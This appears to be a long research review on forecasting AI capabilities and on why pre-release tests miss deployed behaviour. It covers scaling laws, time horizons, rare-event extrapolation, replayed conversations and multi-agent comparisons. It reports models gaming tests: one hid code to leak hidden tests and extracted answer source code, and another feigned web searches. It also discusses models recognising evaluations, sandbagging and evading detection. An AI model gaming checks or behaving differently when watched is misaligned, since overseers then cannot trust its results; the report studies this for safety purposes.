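The researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how strongly the result at each stage correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage, conversion to an ordinary probability, doesn't change the ranking of models, so it doesn't weaken the correlation. After the third stage, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth stage weakened the correlation further.

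Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict partly because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It scores 1 if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, since each wrong answer then has 0.2, but 0 if a single wrong answer has all 0.6. A larger model could therefore give the correct answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still lose the point, because one wrong answer has become more probable than the correct one.

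Averaging over many questions does not cancel these effects. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another may or may not change the score, depending on how close each was to overtaking the correct answer. The Brier score, which is calculated from the probabilities themselves instead of only the top choice, did not restore the lost link. This weakens the hope, encouraged by the 2023 paper, that smoother metrics would be enough.

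To predict a multiple-choice score properly, forecasters would have to predict the probability a model assigns to each wrong answer on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise as the correct answer's probability rises, but they vary by several orders of magnitude. For now, it is safer to forecast the log probability of the correct answer and treat any conversion to a percentage score as rough.

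### Finding an ability before it appears

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance on a task, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models on the task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

They describe performance with a line that is flat up to a certain point and then rises:

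P = g + m × max(Lₑ − L, 0).

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the slope after the ability appears and Lₑ is the loss at which it appears. Fine-tuning on n examples moves Lₑ according to

Lₑ(n) = k(log n)^a + q,

where k, a and q are constants that the researchers estimate from many fine-tuning runs. They then set n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

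To test the method, the researchers fitted these formulas to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with results from models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four tasks. The researchers then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it could predict the ability in models with up to 4.3 times as much training computation. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), 2.3 times on a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

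Pimpale and colleagues quote an estimate that the computation used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, these ranges would give 8 to 19 months' notice. Better training methods could shorten the notice, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss.

Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data, so the forecast illustrates the method but doesn't confirm that it works. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

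A newer method gives small models hints. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, either showed a model part of a worked solution or let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token it wrote. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, H, even in models that scored almost nothing without it. One formula covers scale and help together:

P = max(F, l + (u − l)σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃)).

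In this formula, c is the logarithm of training computation, F is the floor score of weak models, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. β₁ and β₂ measure the effects of scale and help, and β₃ sets the curve's position. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

One experiment used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. A forecast using only a teacher and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests examined, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off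 by 3 points.

A thousandfold range is far better than Snell and colleagues' fourfold range, but the two are not directly comparable because one method predicts a score and the other predicts the point at which an ability appears. The thousandfold result also comes from one series of models on one test, and it needed several training runs at nearly every level of computation. With a single run at each level, the average error over different starting points rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method was also tested only on past data, since the largest models already existed. Hints of this kind also require a worked solution to each problem. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that agents could receive the first part of a successful run as a hint, but they have not tried it.

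### Pooling models from different developers

Fine-tuning and hints work best on a series of models that differ only in scale, which outsiders rarely have. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, use published models from many developers instead. The analyst tabulates each model's benchmark scores, then finds the weighted sum of those scores that varies most across models. Pimpale and colleagues report that this sum, the first principal component, accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

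Within a family f of similar models, the number S rises with the logarithm of training computation, and an S-shaped curve links S to success on a particular task:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f, and P = σ(wS + b).

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently a family turns computation into general ability, and they differ between developers. The constants w and b are specific to the task and are the same for every family. Researchers can therefore estimate w and b using dozens of models from different developers, even if each developer has released only two or three.

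However, forecasters do not know the constants for a model family that does not exist yet. If better algorithms make the next family more efficient, a forecast based on older families will be too low. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also points out that training after the main run can raise scores substantially without changing the amount of computation entered in the formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formulas with a neural network that learns to predict how performance will develop, but still describes predicting task performance reliably as unsolved.

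Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores from release dates, so they don't need computation figures, which most leading developers no longer publish. They fit a straight line that links the release date to a general measure of ability, such as a model's Elo rating in Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. For this line, they use only models that were the best when released. They link the rating to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve fitted to all the available models.

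They tested six versions of this procedure on 38 models, each time using earlier models to predict later ones. The typical error was 8 percentage points when they predicted a principal component from the date and then the benchmark score from that component, and 9.5 points when they used Elo ratings as the intermediate step. Predicting the benchmark score directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so these figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for a year or more ahead.

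### Time horizons and capability indices

Benchmarks stop being useful for trends once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR's time horizon lasts longer because testers can keep adding harder tasks to the same scale. They record how long skilled people take on each task, run agents on the same tasks and fit a curve such as

P = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time that a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon at 50% success and b is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is 38% of the 50% horizon. To describe a trend, analysts assume that horizons grow exponentially,

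h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/d),

where h₀ is the horizon at the start, T the number of months since then and d the doubling time. Small differences in d have large effects. A doubling time of 8 months means growth of 2.8 times in a year, while 4.7 months means 5.9 times.

AISI applies the method to cybersecurity. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks like those in its test that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of these even with the token limit, so the test can no longer measure these models' horizons precisely. Without the limit, their success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

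METR has had similar trouble. METR (2026) reported that the measured time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how testers treat its attempts to cheat. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

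A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. Analysts can build one by fitting the educational-testing curve from earlier in this report to many models and benchmarks at once, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. This puts a model that scores full marks on easy benchmarks on the same scale as one that scores 10% on hard ones. Unlike a time horizon, an index has no natural unit, so it is mainly useful for showing whether progress has become faster.

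METR used an index in this way to study Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the improvement that followed. METR warned that the index may overstate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

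### How past forecasts turned out

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how well agents would perform on three benchmarks in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, they expected agents to score 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best available. They made separate forecasts because scores depended heavily on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their own simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

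Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the higher forecast and within the method's typical error. The researchers had expected their forecasts to be too low, because they did not account for models that use more computation while answering. Anthropic used its own harness, so its result does not test the lower forecast of 54%, which assumed a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The result also does not test the forecasts for other benchmarks, which were 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of security exercises, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering on which experts score 1.

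AISI's estimates of growth in cybersecurity capabilities predicted later results less well. In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated this figure for some cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026, AISI had revised its doubling time to 4.7 months. Starting from a time horizon of 16 minutes, the original trend would have reached 45 minutes after a year, and the revised trend 94 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

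AISI had cautioned that its fitted curve was not a prediction. It had also checked whether any single model determined the result, and found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one of the models before Mythos Preview. The check was sound, but it could not show whether the next models would follow the same curve. Estimates of doubling time also depend on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

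Panels of people were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

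The year was not over, but the question asked about a maximum, so later models could only raise the answer. Unless METR revised its measurement, the experts' median could be at most 18 minutes too high, but it could be many hours too low. The median also implied a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, while AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 6 hours.

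Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In early 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was surprisingly good, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded even the raised expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

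These surprises are not independent, since several involve the same few models. They also concern tasks that a computer can check. People who use benchmark trends to predict AI's performance on ordinary work may instead overestimate progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but they fit METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement.

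### Which kinds of forecast held

Forecasts have been most successful for training loss and for performance on tasks that models can already partly do. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but only for tasks on which the smaller models already scored above chance. Average performance across many tasks is also easier to predict than performance on a single task. Pimpale and colleagues cite a study by Owen, who could predict models' overall performance on a large collection of tasks but not on individual ones. This is a problem for safety work, because a dangerous capability is usually the ability to do a particular task.

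Benchmark forecasts for about a year ahead have been useful when they specified the harness, although the SWE-bench result is only one case. Forecasts of growth rates got the direction right but the speed wrong, and since late 2025 growth has mostly been faster than expected. The least reliable forecasts are about when a model will first do something that no smaller model can do at all. Researchers have used fine-tuning and hints to predict this in experiments on past models, but there is no public record of anyone using either method to predict a new ability in a leading model before its release.

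A forecaster could reasonably start from the recent trend rather than assume a slowdown, and allow a wider upper margin of error for tasks that are easy to check. For work that depends on judgement, the trend is better treated as an upper estimate. The forecast also needs revising whenever an important new model appears, since AISI replaced its estimate of an eight-month doubling time after only about three months.

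## Why tests before release can miss what happens in use

An accurate forecast of a test score helps an operator only if the test resembles real use. During training or before release, testers run a model under conditions they set themselves. They usually give it far fewer tasks than it will receive from users, and often less time and fewer tools. Some of these differences make the model look weaker or safer than it is, while others make it look more capable, so anyone relying on a result has to correct for each error separately.

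### Too few tests

If testers run n independent tests and see no failures, they can find the highest failure rate r still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, by solving

(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A clean result in 1,000 tests therefore still allows a rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at ten million uses a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 tests cannot establish that.

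The chance that a behaviour with rate r occurs at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The table gives this chance for a behaviour that occurs once in a million uses on average.

| Tests or uses | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that so many people use publicly released language models that events developers could hardly ever observe in testing will occur often enough to matter.

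The arithmetic assumes that every use carries the same risk. Suppose instead that one request in 10,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do. The chance of seeing a failure then depends on how many different requests testers try. Running 1,000 different requests ten times each gives them a 9.5% chance, while running 10,000 different requests once each gives them a 63% chance.

### Extrapolating from near misses

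A model that refuses a request may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet happened. They call a request's chance of producing the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate p by running the same request many times or, if they have the model's token probabilities, by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

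Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, then provides the forecast. The researchers convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores in the test set. To these they fit the line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, and a and b are constants. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

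Along this line, each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −log p for the worst request shrinks by a constant percentage, which is a third in this made-up example.

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

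If no request that testers tried worked more than once in 10,000 attempts, they would expect someone among the first 100,000 users to find one that works about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, which implies that the misses were often very large. Most of them involved probabilities so small that the absolute error was under 2 percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

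These results depend on the test requests coming from the same population as the real ones. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and users find new purposes for a model. If a failure requires a tool that nobody connected during testing, the test set may contain no near misses from which to forecast it. With only ten points on the line, the forecast also varies with the requests in the sample. The researchers needed to check their forecasts, so they never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion, a factor of a million, goes well beyond their evidence.

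Estimating tiny probabilities also takes a lot of computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less. It pauses partly written answers and gives more computation to those that look likely to end in the rare event. The method identifies these answers from the model's internal activity, which outside testers often cannot see.

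### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more representative by building them from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and, after release, compared the counts with what happened in use.

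Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates. The predictions were better for only 11 of the 20 kinds than assuming the previous model's rates, and no better on average. They were more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the replay was closer for 8.

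The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the live product. If the two had matched, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

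The main results exclude business accounts, coding agents and access through other companies' software, so they are weak evidence about networks of agents. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools act on files and websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's internal coding agent, another model with access to the original code and past tool results simulated the tools' responses. When a model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

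A replay also covers only a sample of conversations. If a catastrophic failure occurs on average once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

### Conditions that hide or exaggerate an ability

Weak elicitation makes an ability look smaller than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model and found that the fixed set had understated the ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tester can check for this error by tuning the prompts and harness on some tasks and measuring the result on others.

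AISI's experiments with token limits showed that small budgets have the same effect, especially on long tasks. Testers can report results at several budgets, including the largest an operator would plausibly allow, and note whether performance was still rising at the largest one.

Testing an agent alone misses what it could do with help, such as passing the forbidden part of a task to a less cautious model. It can also miss failures, because agents that work well alone may overwrite one another's files. Testing the agent with the other agents and shared files it will have in use corrects for both problems.

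Other test conditions make a system look more capable than it would be in use. AISI's simulated corporate networks had no defenders, for example, so success there does not show that an agent could complete the same attack while a security team tried to stop it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of the tests that replayed real conversations as tests, which is a strong argument for building tests from real use.

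Li and colleagues tested 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Size may not be the main reason. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that across 37 open models, awareness depended more on whether developers had trained a model to follow instructions than on its size.

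A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. Researchers measure whether it does by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published such a measurement from one stage of the training of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes it in more detail. During this stage, the share of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The stage was meant to improve o3's abilities, included no alignment tests and came before any safety training.

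Later measurements do not form a clear trend, partly because companies use different tests. Li and colleagues note that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the measured rate rose from 20% to 80% over training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its report on the model's tests and risks, described written awareness as significantly higher than in earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor, but Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic also found significant awareness in Claude Mythos 5, not all of it written down. A fall in written awareness is therefore weak evidence that models have become less aware of being tested.

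Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo found that o3's belief that it was being tested affected how often it misbehaved. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in many alignment tests, o3's rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed high during this stage of training, even though it often reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

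A simple calculation shows how far awareness could distort a result. Let q be the share of test runs that the model recognises, u its rate of misbehaviour in the other runs and v its rate in recognised ones. The observed rate is

r = (1 − q)u + qv.

Tests hide the most misbehaviour when the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. In that case v, the misbehaviour rate in recognised tests, is 0, and u, the rate in unrecognised tests, is r/(1 − q), where r is the rate measured across all tests and q is the share of tests the model recognises. If r is 0.5% and q is 20%, u is only 0.63%. If q is 99%, u could be 50%, and the test result is almost no guide to behaviour in use. Counting how often the model writes that it is being tested gives a low estimate of q, and counting how often it answers correctly when asked directly gives a high one, so the correction can be anywhere from negligible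 to very large.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a simulation than in real use because it infers that its actions have no consequences. On tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its draft submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

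The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An agent's measured success rate depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails at three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers discard the four cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding attempts also shrinks the sample, and Sol's cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

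An agent that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as failure therefore probably understates the agent's ability, while counting it as success overstates its ability to do the intended work. Security teams also have reason to worry about an agent that can find a hole in the test, so it makes sense to report all three values and describe the cheating separately.

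METR did not consider any of its figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR may worry more, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

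### When systems do worse in real use

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its offices, and the shop lost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a second attempt with better models, better tools and a second agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

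This is one case and not a controlled comparison, but it shows how an agent can succeed with one group of users and fail with another. Benchmarks seldom include customers who try to talk an agent into a discount, and they tend to consist of separate tasks with clear endings. An agent that completes each step with 80% probability finishes a five-step job only 33% of the time unless someone corrects its mistakes. Naam's comparison of METR's trend with research work at OpenAI, described earlier, also suggests that progress on benchmarks can overstate progress on real tasks.

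Tests of misbehaviour can also show failures rising when they are falling in use, or the reverse. Williams and colleagues compared real use with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies in use. The test is still useful for showing how a model responds to difficult requests, but it was a poor guide to whether ordinary users would see more failures. Among the categories that changed most, it got the direction of change right in 7 of 13 cases, compared with 12 of 13 for the replayed conversations.

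### Do safety margins, repeated tests and staged release cover the gap?

Developers can reply that they do not need exact forecasts. They can require a margin between a model's measured ability and a dangerous level, test the model repeatedly, and release it to a few users first.

Some margins are based on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on earlier models. Such comparisons are reasonable because an earlier model has a record in real use. But if both models recognise the same tests, or testers fail to draw out the full capabilities of either, the comparison will not reveal the resulting error.

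It is also hard to know how large a margin should be. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the top of the confidence interval was 2.2 times as high. A threefold margin would have covered that uncertainty, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count cheating changed the estimate at least 24-fold.

Repeating a test reduces random error and can catch changes after an update, but it does not remove an error that every repetition shares, such as a budget that is always too small. Repetition is still worthwhile, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this variation, but an operator would have to allow for those too.

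Staged release is the strongest part of the reply because it tests the model on tasks from real users. Its value depends on how much the model is used during the trial and what share of failures someone notices. Suppose a developer sends 1% of ten million daily uses to a new model. In a week, a one-in-a-million behaviour has a 50% chance of occurring. If monitors recognise only one occurrence in ten, the chance of detecting it that week is 7%. After full release, the behaviour would occur about ten times a day.

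A small first stage also cannot reproduce effects that depend on how many agents run the new model. A convention that needs a quarter of all agents to adopt it may never take hold while the new model runs only 1% of them. Staged release therefore works well for failures that are fairly common, visible and reversible, but a rare failure that does serious harm the first time it happens needs safeguards that work even if no one has seen it before.

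### Corrections and their likely direction

The errors overlap, so multiplying all the corrections together would count some errors twice. Where possible, testers can change one condition, rerun the test and measure the difference.

| Source of error | Correction | Likely direction if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Few tests, no failures | Use 3/n as the upper limit and forecast for the expected number of uses | Understates the number of failures |
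| Weak elicitation | Tune prompts and harness for each model, then test on new tasks | Understates ability |
| Short budget | Test at several budgets, up to the largest plausible one | Understates ability, especially on long tasks |
| Agent tested alone | Test it with the agents and shared files it will have in use | Usually understates what the system can do; may hide conflicts between agents |
| Tasks simpler than real work | Add unclear goals, difficult users, defenders and long sequences of steps | Overstates ability in real work |
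| Model recognises the test | Replay real conversations and calculate the worst case | Usually understates misbehaviour, but can overstate it |
| Cheating | Report results with cheating counted as failure, discarded and counted as success | Understates ability if counted as failure; overstates it if counted as success |
| Users or tools change after release | Use recent conversations and the live product's software, then check against real rates | Either direction |

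## Estimating what a group of agents can do that one cannot

When testers run an agent together with the other agents it will meet in use, they learn what the group can do, but not why. A group can score higher than one agent because it spends more tokens, looks in more places, or makes more attempts, even if the agents don't help one another. The cause matters for forecasting because an ability that comes from communication can appear as soon as someone connects agents that passed their tests individually.

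A group can finish a task sooner, succeed at it more reliably, or complete a task that no single agent completes. Plenty of evidence supports the gain in speed, but much less supports the other two.

### The equal-budget comparison

Suppose one agent ordinarily has a budget of B. To find out what communication adds to a group of k agents, testers can compare three ways of spending kB: one agent with the whole budget, k independent agents with B each, and k communicating agents with B each. For the independent agents, only the best result counts. If S is the success rate, the group's advantage over one ordinary agent splits into three parts:

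S_team − S_one(B) = [S_one(kB) − S_one(B)] + [S_ind − S_one(kB)] + [S_team − S_ind].

A group's advantage over one agent combines the effects of a larger budget, dividing that budget among separate attempts, and communication. In a made-up example, one agent solves 20% of tasks, or 45% with ten times its usual budget. Ten independent agents solve 50%, and ten communicating agents solve 60%. The communicating group scores 40 points higher than one agent with its usual budget, but communication accounts for only 10 of those points. The group shows a collective capability only if it beats both the single agent with the larger budget and the independent agents.

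Many published comparisons equalize something other than the total budget, such as time. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 1 to 1,024 GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild complex programs from scratch. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the share of tests passed rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024. But the largest group had 6,144 agent-hours, which would take a single agent 256 days. The experiment measures what a group can do by a deadline, and a single agent might have reached the same score with more time.

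Scores reported by developers can raise the same problem. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a group (R&D World, 2026). Unless both had the same token budget, extra tokens could explain some or all of the difference. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams also outscored single agents, but they made 44 to 140 tool calls per task, compared with 19 to 22 for a single agent.

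The agents being compared also need equal access to information, tools and places to look. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The group found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but each had to search a particular section of code.

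The group found 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, about three times the independent agents' 3.2. However, about half of the group's findings lay outside the core directories, and the independent agents could not have found those because they were restricted to the core directories. Within the core directories, the group found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable there.

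Even this comparison is rough. The figure of 4.9 may be too low for the group, because the 27 million tokens include those it spent elsewhere. The rate for the independent agents is also uncertain, since 21 findings, if they occur at random, are compatible with a true rate of 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens. Choosing where to look may be a real strength of the group, whose members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To test this, testers could give independent agents 27 million tokens to search all of the code, then remove duplicate findings. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so a security team would gain from using both.

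An equal-budget comparison shows where an ability comes from, but not how dangerous the group is. An attacker who can afford 1,000 agents may not care that one agent could have done the same work more cheaply in a year. Forecasters therefore also need to know what the group can do with the largest budget anyone is likely to give it.

### Speed and the parallelization parameter

In *RoboTeam* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol controlled teams of robot arms, either as one agent or as several. Within six hours, the three multi-agent systems each completed 22 or 23 tasks, and the single agent completed 14. With up to 24 hours per task, all four systems each completed between 27 and 29. A tester who stopped at six hours could have mistaken what was mostly a difference in speed for a large difference in ability. On tasks that both a multi-agent system and the single agent completed, the multi-agent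 system was typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast but used more tokens.

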